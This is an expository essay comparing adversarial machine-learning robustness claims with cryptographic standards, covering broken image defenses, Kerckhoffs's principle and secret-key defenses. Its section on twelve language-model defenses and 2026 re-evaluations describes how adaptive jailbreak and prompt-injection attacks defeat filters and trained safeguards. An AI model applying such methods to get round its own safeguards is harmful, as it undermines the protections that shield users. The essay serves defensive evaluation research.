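A defense is judged against its published robust accuracy, as a cipher is judged against brute force. A published figure of 60% can mean that the designers' attack left 60% of the labels correct, which stays true whatever anyone discovers later. Anyone who wants to rely on the model needs the figure to mean that no permitted attack leaves less than 60% correct, a claim that a single better attack refutes. Carlini and colleagues hold designers to this second meaning. If a later attack reduces a claimed 99% to 80%, they write, "The original result is wrong," and they want future papers to quote 80%.

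The baseline is therefore only as good as the attack used to measure it. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) scored attack programs by how close each came to the best result any tested attack achieved. One well-known attack scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. A designer who picks the wrong library can publish too high a robustness figure.

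### What an attack refutes

Suppose the designers of a defense test it on 10,000 images and claim a robust accuracy of 60%, meaning the model still classified 6,000 images correctly under their attack. Three other researchers then attack the same model on the same images, staying within the threat model. Their attacks reduce robust accuracy to 57%, 30% and 0%.

If a defense is reported to keep 60% accuracy under attack on 10,000 test images, and a new attack lowers that to 57%, the reported figure is wrong. The new attack fools the model on at least 300 images that the designers counted as safe. Chance can't explain the difference, because the images are the same. Even if the claim is about all images of this kind, the sampling error for 10,000 images is only about half a point. But the defense is about as useful as before, unless a rival scored between 57% and 60% and now ranks above it.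 An attacker who could already fool the model on 40% of the images gains little from fooling it on 43%.

The attack that leaves 30% accuracy probably also refutes the defense's usefulness, depending on the alternatives. If ordinary adversarial training keeps 44%, nobody has a reason to choose the new defense. Its central idea may still have some merit, since an undefended model would usually fall to about 0% at this budget. The remaining 30% could come from the new idea or from adversarial training that the designers added to it. Finding out requires attacking a model that uses the idea alone.

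If an attack reduces a defended model's accuracy to 0%, the claimed accuracy is wrong and the defense is useless. The central idea has also failed, at least as the designers implemented it and under the threat model tested, because the model does no better than one without a defense.

### The ICLR 2018 defenses

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from papers at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Their designers all claimed robustness against an attacker who knows the whole model. The researchers left out two defenses with proofs and one whose designers claimed security only against attackers without access to the model's weights. They judged each defense under the threat model in its own paper and ran between 100 and 10,000 gradient steps, as many as each attack needed to converge. Rebuilding the defenses took them five times as long as evaluating their security.

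Seven of the nine relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, which are useless for finding damaging images even where these exist. In some cases the defense contained a step function, as in thermometer encoding, and the attackers got past it with a smooth approximation. Others made random changes to the image or the network, so that a gradient computed for one random choice was misleading for the next, and the attackers averaged over many choices. They broke six of the seven defenses completely and one partially. For some of them the paper gives a direct comparison:

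| Defense | Accuracy claimed | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations, such as compressing the image | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which "purifies" the image first | 46% | 9% |

The designers of random resizing had considered an attack over many random choices but dismissed it as computationally impossible. The attack proved feasible and reduced accuracy to 0%. Another defense randomly switches off parts of the network, and its designers had tested only a single gradient step. Averaging ten gradients at every step and fixing a numerical fault reduced that defense's accuracy to 0% too.

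Thermometer encoding with adversarial training is a real example of the 30% result. The combination kept 30% accuracy, while adversarial training alone kept nearly 50% at the same budget. Adding the encoding made the model worse, apparently because the designers trained it against a weak attack. If the table had not included a result for the encoding alone, readers might have credited the encoding with the 30%.

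Defense-GAN was only partially broken, since its underlying idea failed but much of its accuracy survived. It replaces each image of a handwritten digit with the nearest image that a generator network can produce, on the theory that adversarial examples lie outside the generator's range. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples inside that range. A perfect version of the defense would leave these unchanged, and so would have 0% accuracy. The actual program finds the nearest image only approximately. Nobody intended this imperfection as protection, but it happens to disrupt the attack, and even the best attack on the program succeeded only 45% of the time.

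The claims for two defenses held up. One was the adversarial training of Madry and colleagues, with 47% accuracy under attack. The other was a variant whose designers had claimed only 16%, at about half the perturbation budget, where Madry's method kept over 70%. They claimed so little because they had tested their own model with a strong attack. A defense can therefore be poor and still count as unbroken by this criterion, and careful designers' claims are harder to refute than those of careless designers with a better model.

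### AutoAttack and the small reductions

Athalye and colleagues had fitted their attacks to each defense by hand. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, wanted a minimum test that anyone could run without adjusting it. They traced many failures of the usual gradient attack to its loss and its step size, which researchers choose in advance and often choose badly. When a model is extremely confident, the gradient of the usual loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Designers can cause this by accident, since multiplying all of a model's internal scores by a constant can make the gradient vanish without changing any labels.

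AutoAttack runs four attacks on each image, and the defense fails on that image if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of an improved gradient attack, which adjusts its step size as it runs and includes a loss that rescaling the model's outputs doesn't affect. The other two are existing attacks, one of which uses no gradients. With the published settings, AutoAttack takes up to 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 gradient-free queries per image.

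Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from recent papers, none with random components. For 48 of them, it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported. The reduction was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the published figure, which the designers had obtained with an attack that needed far more computation. Croce and Hein also tested nine settings of randomized defenses, and accuracy was lower than published in all nine, by more than 10 points in seven.

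The largest group in the main results, 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at a budget of 8/255, splits quite cleanly into two clusters. Fourteen models lost less than 5 points and nine lost between 11 and 40. Of the other two, one lost 5.74 points and the other was the model whose reported figure held up. The two clusters probably reflect different faults in the original tests. Madry's model fell from 47.04% to 44.04%, and each of the ensemble's two gradient attacks came within a point of that result on its own. The original attack therefore seems to have worked but been slightly too weak. A model by Zhang and Xu fell from 68.7% to 36.45%. The gradient attack with the usual loss left it at 71.4%, while the one with the new loss brought it down to 37.5%, so the usual attack barely works on this model.

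The ranking changed as a result. Zhang and Xu had claimed the highest accuracy of the 25, but their model now ranked below Madry's, which was two years older. The model by Carmon and colleagues now ranked first, although its accuracy had dropped from 62.5% to 59.53%.

Croce and Hein lowered the reported robust accuracy of 48 of 49 models but claimed to have identified only "several broken defenses", so they did not count every reduction as a break. They described adversarial training as one of the few approaches "which could not be defeated so far", although they had lowered the accuracy of its best-known example by 3 points. Small reductions like this resemble certificational attacks in that they show a claim to be false without giving anyone a reason to change models.

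### Twelve language-model defenses

Designers of defenses for language models usually report the attack success rate, for which lower is better. Some of these defenses aim to stop jailbreaks, in which users get a model to produce something its developer has forbidden. Others address prompt injections, in which a third party hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email. The attacker writes text, normally without a perturbation budget to limit how much the input can be changed.

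Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve language model defenses. Some add instructions to the prompt, some train the model on known attacks, some filter inputs or outputs, and some rely on a secret the attacker isn't supposed to know. From a set of general methods, the researchers chose the automated attack they thought most likely to work against each defense. They also held a competition with more than 500 participants. They followed each original paper's evaluation procedure where they could, so their figures can't be used to rank the defenses.

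Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses. Against two defenses that add instructions to the prompt, the success rate rose from as little as 1% with a fixed set of attacks to over 95% with the new ones. Against MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on examples of attacks, it rose from 2% to 96%. PIGuard, the most resistant filter, let through 71% of attacks. In a comparison on a subset of the tests, an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

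These are mostly total breaks, and the researchers describe the twelve defenses as broken "either fully or substantially". By the distinctions above, the attacks plainly refute the defenses' reported numbers, but it is less clear whether they show that filters aren't useful. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters a worthwhile part of a larger system because they stop unsophisticated attackers. A cryptographer would likewise see some use in a weak lock but wouldn't call it secure.

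The paper also explains why the amount of computation an attack uses doesn't affect whether a defense counts as broken. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defense could be secure because breaking it takes more computation than anyone has, but they don't count a defense as secure on those grounds if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day. No defense in the study came close to being hard to break in the cryptographic sense, so the researchers allowed the attacker ample computing power and considered only whether the attack succeeded.

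### Re-evaluations from 2026

The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks has persisted. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports the highest attack success rate against each of several existing defenses. On one small model, the average of these rates rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. Attacks on PIGuard, MetaSecAlign and MELON, which Nasr and colleagues had also tested, succeeded at most 50% of the time, well below the 71% to 96% found in that earlier study. The two studies used different target models and tasks, so neither result corrects the other.

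Attackers gain as much by adapting against agents that browse the web. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks. Fixed injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4% of the tasks. When the attacker could revise the injection up to 64 times, the rate rose to 30.66% for the most resistant agent, based on Sonnet 5, and 95.41% for the least resistant. Privacy research has had a similar problem. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) examines attacks that reconstruct training data from a trained model, and concludes that some defenses had looked private because researchers kept testing them with fixed attacks and settings.

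The length of a test can decide whether a defense appears secure. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran an automated attacker against each defense for up to 500 rounds. The strongest defenses that relied on the model's own judgement held for 247 to 277 rounds, then failed almost completely. A tester who stopped after 200 rounds would have reported them as secure. Filtering the model's output worked better, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. If those attacks were independent, this attacker's success rate would be below about 1 in 5,000, but a more capable attacker might still succeed.

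Some defenses have survived a re-evaluation. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports an attempt to break Progent, which restricts an agent's actions by rules enforced outside the model. A standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. The adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. This is weaker evidence for Progent than it looks, because an attacker who knows the defense can still use the standard attack, so her best rate should be at least 4.2%. The lower figure suggests that the adaptive attack was a poor one. The paper calls the contrast with defenses inside the model "suggestive, not conclusive".

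The situation has changed little for images. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a continuing cycle of new defenses and adaptive attacks that break them, and finds no defense that is scalable, provable and robust in practice.

### A break or a correction

Researchers in adversarial machine learning treat a small reduction in a defense's measured robust accuracy as a correction rather than a break. The clearest evidence is RobustBench, the public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues built on AutoAttack. A separate column lists the best known robust accuracy, which they update when another attack finds a lower figure. In the 2021 version of the CIFAR-10 table, the leading model had 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.56% in that column, a difference of two images out of 10,000. The runner-up's two figures differed by one image. Nobody called either model broken,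 and both kept their places.

Others then use the corrected figure. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust and ordinary models, takes its 98 robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 from RobustBench, which lists their accuracy under AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) saved computation by dropping one of AutoAttack's four attacks and shortening the others. The resulting accuracies were about half a point higher than on the RobustBench leaderboard, which the researchers considered harmless because they had treated all their models alike. That is reasonable for models that have already passed the full test, but it would be risky for new ones, since a weak attack can overstate one model's accuracy by half a point and another's by 30.

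No agreed threshold separates a correction from a break. Carlini, crediting Evans, put the attack success rate at 50% for a typical machine learning defense and 100% for a broken one. Others use "broken" or a similar term at lower rates. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues counted eight defenses against prompt injection as bypassed because the attacks succeeded more than half the time. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark in which language models attack image defenses, avoids the need for a threshold by scoring each attack from 0% to 100%.

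Machine learning follows the cryptographic norm only in part. Both fields accept that one counterexample refutes an exact claim, and both expect people to quote the best known attack from then on. Cryptographers also call the cipher broken at that point, whereas machine learning researchers reserve the word for attacks that greatly reduce a defense's claimed robustness. A claim that is off by 3 points has little consequence for the defense's designers.

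Leniency toward small reductions in robust accuracy makes some sense, because cryptographic and machine learning claims differ in kind. The claim that no attack beats brute force is either true or false, while a claim of 60% robust accuracy can be nearly right. Cryptographers also take certificational attacks seriously because they expect attacks to improve, as they did with SHA-1. In machine learning, small reductions in robust accuracy have so far been a poor warning of larger ones. Madry's model lost only 3 points between 2018 and 2020, while thermometer encoding went from 50% to 0% in a single paper. Such collapses look more like the break of SIKE, which came without an earlier partial attack on the scheme itself.

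Small reductions also differ from certificational attacks, such as the biclique attack on AES, because they come from attacks that people can actually run. Anyone with a graphics processor can run AutoAttack. For the defense that fell from 60% to 57%, the 300 additional images are real failures that an attacker could exploit the same day, and they matter little only because the attacker already had 4,000 others.

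## What the attacker is assumed to know

A security claim has to state what the attacker knows as well as what she can do. Cryptographers assume that she knows everything about a cipher except the key, a rule called Kerckhoffs's principle. Researchers who test machine learning defenses cite the same principle, but they usually give the attacker more than it requires. They assume that she knows how the defense works and has every weight of the model, which leaves the defender with almost nothing that corresponds to a key.

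### Kerckhoffs's principle

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher. He was writing for the French army, which then used a code dictionary, a book of substitutes for words and phrases. His second requirement, now known as Kerckhoffs' principle, is that the system "must not require secrecy and can be stolen by the enemy without causing trouble" (English version in Petitcolas, 2023, *Kerckhoffs' Principle*). The third is that the correspondents must be able to remember the key without notes and change it whenever they like.

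Kerckhoffs meant secrecy about the material part of the system, such as tables, dictionaries and mechanical devices, rather than the key. An army has to give these to many people, and even if nobody is corrupt, the enemy may capture them in any engagement where one of those people is present. A system that depends on keeping them secret is therefore fit only for commanders in chief, and the French army did restrict enciphered messages to them, with few exceptions. During Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet and used it to help his side retake two towns.

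The requirement that a cipher stay secure after the enemy captures it doesn't oblige anyone to publish it. But Kerckhoffs went further and advised the war ministry to accept only a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy.

Claude Shannon stated the principle mathematically in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). He defined a secrecy system as a set of transformations $T_1, \dots, T_m$, one for each key, that turn messages into ciphertexts, together with the probability $p_i$ of choosing each key. He assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used", meaning all the $T_i$ and all the $p_i$, but not which key the sender chose. Under this assumption, a system with only one key has no secrecy, because the enemy knows as much as the intended reader.

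Shannon answered the objection that real codebreakers often don't know the system by counting uncertainty about the design as part of the key. Suppose the enemy thinks the sender may have used any of 1,000 designs, all equally likely. We can treat these as one large system whose key includes the choice of design, which adds $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits. That is little compared with a 128-bit key, and the design is harder to change than the rest of the key. Shannon also argued that assuming the enemy knows the system is safe because it is pessimistic, and realistic in the long run because designers must expect the enemy to find out their system eventually.

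### Leaks and scrutiny

One of the two reasons to design a cipher this way is that a leaked design is harder to replace than a leaked key. A widely used design is built into many devices and known to many people, so it will probably leak, and then everyone has to replace it. If a key leaks, its users pick another. Petitcolas extends the idea to security systems in general, arguing that every secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace.

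Kerckhoffs doubted how easily a key could be replaced. Some of his contemporaries argued that a weak cipher was good enough if the army could change the key at will. He agreed that this ability was essential, but called it a deceptive advantage that nobody should count on through a long campaign. Until the key changes, an enemy who has solved one message can immediately read every other message sent with it. A key is therefore easy to change only if its users are in a position to change it, which will matter for models built into devices.

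The other reason for the principle is that it allows scrutiny. Saltzer and Schroeder included "open design" among their basic principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They wanted protection to depend on keys, which are easier to guard, rather than on attackers' ignorance of the mechanism. Many reviewers can then examine the mechanism without endangering its users.

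Weak ciphers can win approval when there are no competent reviewers. Kerckhoffs complained that French professors were recommending ciphers that an experienced codebreaker could solve in under an hour, and he partly blamed the lack of serious work on codebreaking. He also reported that the war ministry once received an enciphered dispatch while the official who handled the ciphers was away. The minister didn't know the key, so he asked his son, a staff officer, to try without it, and his son read the message within a few hours.

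The risk of a leak and the need for scrutiny are separate concerns. If a company runs its cipher only inside one guarded building, the design may never leak, but it may have faults that no outsider has had the chance to find. If nobody studies a published design, it gets no scrutiny even though it has nothing left to leak. For a machine learning defense, the risk of a leak bears on what a tester should let the attacker know, while the need for scrutiny bears on what the designers should release.

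### What a white-box attacker gets

Carlini and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs's principle as the reason to assume that the attacker fully understands how a defense works. They apply it even to black-box threat models, in which the attacker can't see inside the model and can at most send it inputs, because they think it's unreasonable to expect the defense algorithm itself to stay secret. They also see no justification for studying an attacker who doesn't know that a defense is present. Carlini and Wagner once tested such an attacker to show that some defenses failed even against her, but they now discourage others from citing that work to justify assuming an unaware attacker.

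In a white-box test, the attacker also gets the weights. Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't obviously require this. A model's architecture, training procedure and defense code resemble the design of a cipher, since a designer would describe them in a paper. The weights look more like a key, because they are numbers that the design doesn't determine. Testing a cipher would be pointless if the attacker already had the key.

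Some researchers have concluded that white-box robustness is the wrong goal. Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018) argue in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* that an algorithm is secure only if it contains a secret the attacker doesn't know, and they doubt that white-box defenses will find much practical use.

This is right about encryption, as Shannon's one-key system shows, but wrong about cryptography as a whole. A hash function such as SHA-2 has no key, and anyone can see how it works and compute it. Collisions must exist, because there are more possible messages than hashes, but nobody has found one. A white-box robustness claim is more like a claim about a hash function than one about a cipher, because the claim is that an attacker who knows everything still can't produce a certain kind of input. This is a demanding standard for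 a model, though cryptographers have met a similar one.

### What in a model could serve as a key

Carlini and colleagues accept that, even in white-box testing, a defender may keep a small amount of information from the attacker, provided that the secret is easy to replace and impossible to extract. It is easy to replace if an efficient algorithm can generate a new one after a leak. It is impossible to extract if an attacker can learn nothing about it by querying the system. Cipher designers claim that their keys meet both conditions.

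The weights are hard to replace, because training a new set repeats much of the work of building the model. Replacing them also helps less than changing a cipher's key, which makes anything the attacker knew about the old key useless for new messages. Images that fooled the old model often fool the retrained one too, since adversarial examples tend to carry over between models trained on similar data.

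The weights also fail the test of extraction, because every answer the model gives depends on them. If the interface reports the model's confidence, an attacker can query it with one pixel value raised slightly, then lowered slightly. The difference in confidence, divided by the difference between the two pixel values, approximates one component of the gradient. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so she can estimate the whole gradient at that image with 6,144 queries. This doesn't recover the weights, but she mainly wanted them to compute the gradient. According to Carlini and colleagues, Papernot and others showed in 2017 that an attacker can recover useful gradients even if the model returns only labels.

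Randomness drawn afresh for each query passes both tests, because each draw replaces the last and reveals nothing about the next. Carlini and colleagues regard this as consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle as long as the attacker knows the distribution. But a legitimate secret doesn't guarantee an effective defense. Random resizing, one of the ICLR 2018 defenses, relied on fresh randomness and still failed completely.

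A random defense also has to withstand repeated attempts. If an altered image works for only 5% of the defense's random draws and the attacker can submit it 60 times, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.95^{60}$, or about 95%. An attacker trying to guess a 128-bit AES response would have almost no chance of success even with 60 billion attempts.

Carlini and colleagues give a fixed random vector as an example of a bad secret. The defender draws the vector once and adds it to every output of the model. It would be easy to replace, but a single query reveals it. Suppose the attacker knows the model and computes that its scores for an image should be 2.0, -1.0 and 0.5. The system returns 2.3, -1.4 and 0.6. She subtracts the expected scores from these and gets the vector, which is 0.3, -0.4 and 0.1. A cipher that added the same key to every message would have the same fault, since one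 known plaintext would reveal the key.

### Shuffled pixels

A secret transformation of the input is a more serious candidate, and Taran and colleagues built a defense around one. In their system, a preprocessing block changes each image using a secret key, then passes the result to an ordinary classifier. In their experiments, the block rearranges the pixels in a fixed secret order. The classifier trains on shuffled images, so it can still classify them, though a person could no longer recognize the pictures.

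They claim security against what they call a gray-box attacker. She knows the architecture, has the training and test data, and can see the label the system assigns to any image she submits, but she doesn't know the key. This is close to what Kerckhoffs required. They also want a different key for each installation, so every self-driving car, for example, would have its own classifier.

Taran and colleagues tested the defense on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and of Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format. They used the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), which takes a single gradient step, and three versions of a stronger attack by Carlini and Wagner, which searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. On the digits, the error rate under attack was 92% to 100% for an ordinary classifier and 9% to 18% for the defended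 one. On clothing, it was 61% to 100% for the ordinary classifier and 12% to 28% for the defended one, which mislabeled about 11% of the images even without an attack.

These results don't establish much about the gray-box attacker. The altered images apparently came from ordinary classifiers without a shuffle, so the attacker in the experiment didn't use her knowledge that the defense shuffles pixels. She could have trained a classifier on each of several random pixel orders and searched for images that fooled them all. She could also have ignored gradients and worked from the labels she is allowed to see. The paper leaves gradient-free attacks to future work, although its threat model permits them.

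The paper also argues that nobody could find the key by brute force. This is true, since 784 pixels have about $2^{6413}$ possible orders, but the attacker doesn't need the key, only an image that the system gets wrong. Key length is a useful measure of a good cipher's security because there is no easier way to read a message than to find the key. This defense has no comparable property, so the size of its key is weak evidence of its security.

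The shuffle also does nothing to remove adversarial examples. If $P$ is the shuffle, then

$$\lVert P(x') - P(x) \rVert = \lVert x' - x \rVert$$

for the usual ways of measuring distance, because rearranging the pixels doesn't change how far each one has moved. The classifier behind the shuffle is an ordinary network that faces changes of the ordinary size. An attacker who learned the order could compute the gradient on the shuffled image and put its components back in their original places. We should expect her to succeed about as often as she does against a model with no defense. All of the protection therefore lies in the secret.

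The pixel order has its own weaknesses as a secret. The classifier works only with the order it was trained on, so each change of key requires retraining it. Taran and colleagues acknowledge that training becomes more complex when every installation has its own key. They also assume that an attacker who saw the output of the preprocessing block could easily discover the key or train a substitute for the block, so they want the system to run on protected servers or chips. They don't measure how much an attacker could infer about the order from labels alone.

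### The Taboo Trap

*The Taboo Trap* (Shumailov, Mullins and colleagues, 2019) puts the key inside the network. As a network processes an image, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. The designers first record how large these get on the training data and choose a limit for each layer. They then retrain the network with a penalty for exceeding the limits, until it rarely does so on ordinary images. In use, the system raises an alarm when any activation exceeds its layer's limit. The key is the choice of which activations to restrict and to what ranges.

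The check adds almost no computation, and Shumailov and colleagues designed it for cheap, low-power devices. They aimed only to stop attacks that take little computation and that someone might run on a large scale. With false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary images, the check caught up to 92% of the FGSM images that fooled one CIFAR-10 model. On the same model, it caught at most 5% of the successful images from DeepFool, which improves its altered image over several steps. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that attacks of this kind can break the defense.

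DeepFool doesn't take the trap into account, and the attacker had no key, yet nearly all of her successful images passed without an alarm. This result matters for the comparison with cryptography because keeping the key secret can't help against an attacker who succeeds without knowing that it exists.

The strength of the trap also varies with the key. Shumailov and colleagues tried three keys on a digit classifier. All three caught at least 94% of the FGSM images. Against an attack that takes several gradient steps, two caught more than 90% and one caught 61%. Against DeepFool, the three keys caught 1%, 12% and 6%. Shumailov and colleagues see this variation as an advantage, because a defender can choose a key to suit the attack she expects. In a good cipher, a randomly chosen key is practically certain to be as strong as any other, and the user doesn't have to guess how the attacker will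 proceed.

Shumailov and colleagues concede that attackers may work out the key by submitting various inputs. They suggest changing the key, and say a vendor could sell one version to the public and another to industry. But the key is set during training, so changing it means retraining the model and updating every device that runs it. Kerckhoffs's warning about key changes during a long campaign applies well to cheap devices that their owners rarely update.

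Language model defenses that depend on a secret have done no better so far. Some of the twelve that Nasr and colleagues broke were of this type.

### When concealment helps

Secrecy may still help defenders, even though particular keys have failed. Many deployed models are available only through an interface, where users send an input and receive an answer. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, consider white-box attacks unrealistic against most such systems because companies guard the weights closely. They add that companies can counter attacks that rely on many queries by limiting how many each user may send.

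In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares an altered image on her own substitute model and submits it to the target model. She needs no access to the target's weights and may need only one attempt. Fenaux and colleagues studied how the success of these attacks depends on whether each model is defended. They tested nine attacks using 181 image classifiers, 18 as substitutes and the rest as targets. The perturbation budget was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs.

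On average, attackers did better when the substitute matched the target. Undefended CIFAR-10 models misclassified 77% of the images prepared on undefended substitutes, but only 27% of those prepared on a defended substitute of medium robustness. Defended targets misclassified 15% of the images prepared on undefended substitutes and 21% of those prepared on the defended one, compared with 12% when there was no attack. An attacker therefore benefits from knowing whether the target is defended, and the defender may benefit from hiding it.

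Fenaux and colleagues measured this benefit with a game in which the defender chooses whether to use a defended model and the attacker chooses which kind of substitute model to prepare her images on. Each number below is the share of ImageNet photographs that the target gets wrong under the VNI-FGSM attack.

| | Target undefended | Target defended |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
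| Substitute defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the defender has to announce her choice, she should use a defended model. The attacker responds with a defended substitute, and the error rate is 36.41%. If she can keep her choice secret, she does slightly better by choosing at random. Let $q$ be the probability that she uses an undefended model. An attacker with an undefended substitute causes an error rate of $58.16q + 30.01(1-q)$, and one with a defended substitute causes $34.84q + 36.41(1-q)$. The two rates are equal when $q$ is about 0.215. Both are then 36.07%, which is 0.34 percentage points lower than when she has to announce her choice.

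Disclosing whether the model was defended hurt the defender in 11 of 18 cases, covering nine attacks on each of two image collections, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the best attack, the loss was 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10. Differences this small could easily depend on which models were in the sample, since the ImageNet results rest on only 17 defended targets. But Fenaux and colleagues stress that the defender had only this one fact to hide, and they suspect, though they have not tested it, that a defender with more defenses to choose from would gain more from secrecy.

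The result fits Kerckhoffs's principle better than it first appears. At $q = 0.215$, both of the attacker's options give 36.07%, so knowing $q$ doesn't help her. The defender could publish both models and the probability of using each without losing anything, as long as she hid which one was drawn. In Shannon's terms, the enemy knows the system and the probabilities but not the key. The defender's gain from concealment comes from this random key, which carries less than one bit of information. The study finds that openness hurts the defender because its open defender has to commit to one model and isn't allowed to announce a random choice.

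Such a short key is also easy to extract if the defender draws it only once. An attacker could send a few dozen images prepared on an undefended substitute. An undefended ImageNet model would misclassify about 58% of them and a defended one about 30%, so she could soon tell which model she faced. The attackers in the study can't do this because they contact the target only to deliver the final image. Against an attacker who can send more queries, the defender would have to keep both models running and choose between them again for each image.

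### Hidden weights

A company that keeps its weights secret hides far more than whether the model is defended. Measurements by Fenaux and colleagues suggest that this secrecy gives an undefended CIFAR-10 model almost no protection against an attacker who relies on transfer. The best attack prepared on undefended substitutes caused errors on 98% of the images, so the attacker could hardly have done better with the weights. For undefended ImageNet models, the best attack caused errors on 71% of the images, compared with 24% without an attack.

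Hiding the weights seems to help more when the model is defended. The most effective transfer attack on defended CIFAR-10 models left an average accuracy of 70.5%. The leading model on RobustBench in 2021 kept 66.6% accuracy against attackers who had its weights, and most models on the list kept less. The comparison is rough because these are different sets of models, but hiding a defended model's weights probably adds some points to its accuracy under attack.

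The size of that gain is hard to measure because it depends on how well the attacker chooses a substitute model. Earlier tests of transfer attacks had used only undefended substitutes, and the best of these attacks raised the error rate of defended CIFAR-10 models by 4.6 points. With a defended substitute, the best attack raised it by 17.2 points, 3.73 times as much. The attackers still had no access to the target's weights. They prepared their images on a more suitable model, which they could download from RobustBench. If a defense's measured security depends on hidden weights, it can drop whenever somebody trains a better substitute, possibly without the defender ever knowing.

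Query limits protect against the gradient estimates described earlier, but they are a property of the service, not the model. An attacker can get more queries by opening more accounts. Some attackers don't need gradients at all, such as the human participants who outdid the automated search in the study by Nasr and colleagues.

The weights themselves can also leak. A company that runs its model on its own servers can restrict access to a few employees, which puts it in roughly the position of the commanders in chief in Kerckhoffs's article. A company that builds the model into a car or a household device gives a copy to every buyer, including any who want to attack it. Protected chips make the copy harder to read, but attackers have extracted keys from smart cards, which use such chips. After a leak, the car's owner needs a new model, whereas a smart card's owner can get a new key.

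Kerckhoffs's principle is about what a system's security depends on, so a company can follow it and still keep its weights secret, provided it tests the model as if attackers had them. Carlini and colleagues point out that robustness in a white-box test implies robustness against attackers with less access, but not the other way around. Suppose a model keeps 45% of its accuracy in a white-box test and 70% against the best known transfer attack. The company can rely on the higher figure only while the weights stay secret and no stronger attack appears. Customers who need a figure that would still hold after a leak should count on 45% at most.

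The choice of test matters most when the white-box figure is close to zero, as it would presumably be for the shuffled pixels. The defense then depends entirely on its secret, and a white-box test can't show whether that secret is well kept. A fair test would give attackers the design, the training data, any number of keys of their own and as many queries as a real attacker could make, and withhold only the key in use. Cryptographers test ciphers this way. If the defense passed, its designers would still have to show that they could replace the key in every installed copy before attackers used a leaked one.

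## Who carries the burden of proof

Cryptographers presume that a new cipher is weak, and they can reject it without finding a flaw. Its designers have to give others a reason to trust it, usually by publishing it and letting capable people try to break it for years. Machine learning researchers have accepted part of this rule. They expect the designer of a defense to attack it before publishing, but a defense doesn't have to survive any period of public attack before people rely on it.

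### What a designer owes

Schneier (1998) explained the presumption in "Memo to the Amateur Cipher Designer", published in his newsletter *Crypto-Gram*. He wrote that anyone can easily create a cipher they can't break themselves, but that it is hard to create one that nobody else can break after years of analysis. The only way to prove that a cipher is that strong, he argued, is to have the best cryptographers analyze it for years.

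Designers discard or repair the ciphers they break, so every cipher they publish has survived its designer's attacks. Surviving those attacks is stronger evidence of soundness when the designer is better at breaking ciphers. Suppose that 10 of every 100 new ciphers are sound, and that designers find the flaw in half of the other 90. They publish 55 ciphers, of which 18% are sound. If they instead found the flaw in 95% of the 90, they would publish 14 or 15 ciphers, of which 69% would be sound. These invented numbers illustrate why Schneier wanted designers to have broken many ciphers before they offered one of their own.

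He applied this to Twofish, a cipher he had designed with five colleagues. He wrote that anyone could have designed something like it, and that its strength lay in the analysis. The team had spent over 1,000 hours attacking it, including simplified versions and variants. He said they would have had no confidence in that work if they hadn't already broken many other ciphers.

Schneier's memo lists what an unknown designer has to do before cryptographers will look at a cipher. The designer should describe it in standard notation, compare it with earlier designs and publish it without a patent. The designer should also show why each major attack in the literature fails against it, which Schneier expected to take months and fill a large mathematical document. Finally, the designer has to explain why anyone would want the cipher. It has to be faster or smaller than the alternatives, because being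 unbroken isn't an advantage when almost any design is secure with enough rounds.

Even a designer who does all this may get no response from cryptographers, who have limited time. According to Schneier, they choose ciphers that are interesting or likely to yield a publication. These tend to come from respected designers, large deployed systems or the academic literature. A cipher may therefore remain unbroken because nobody has tried to break it.

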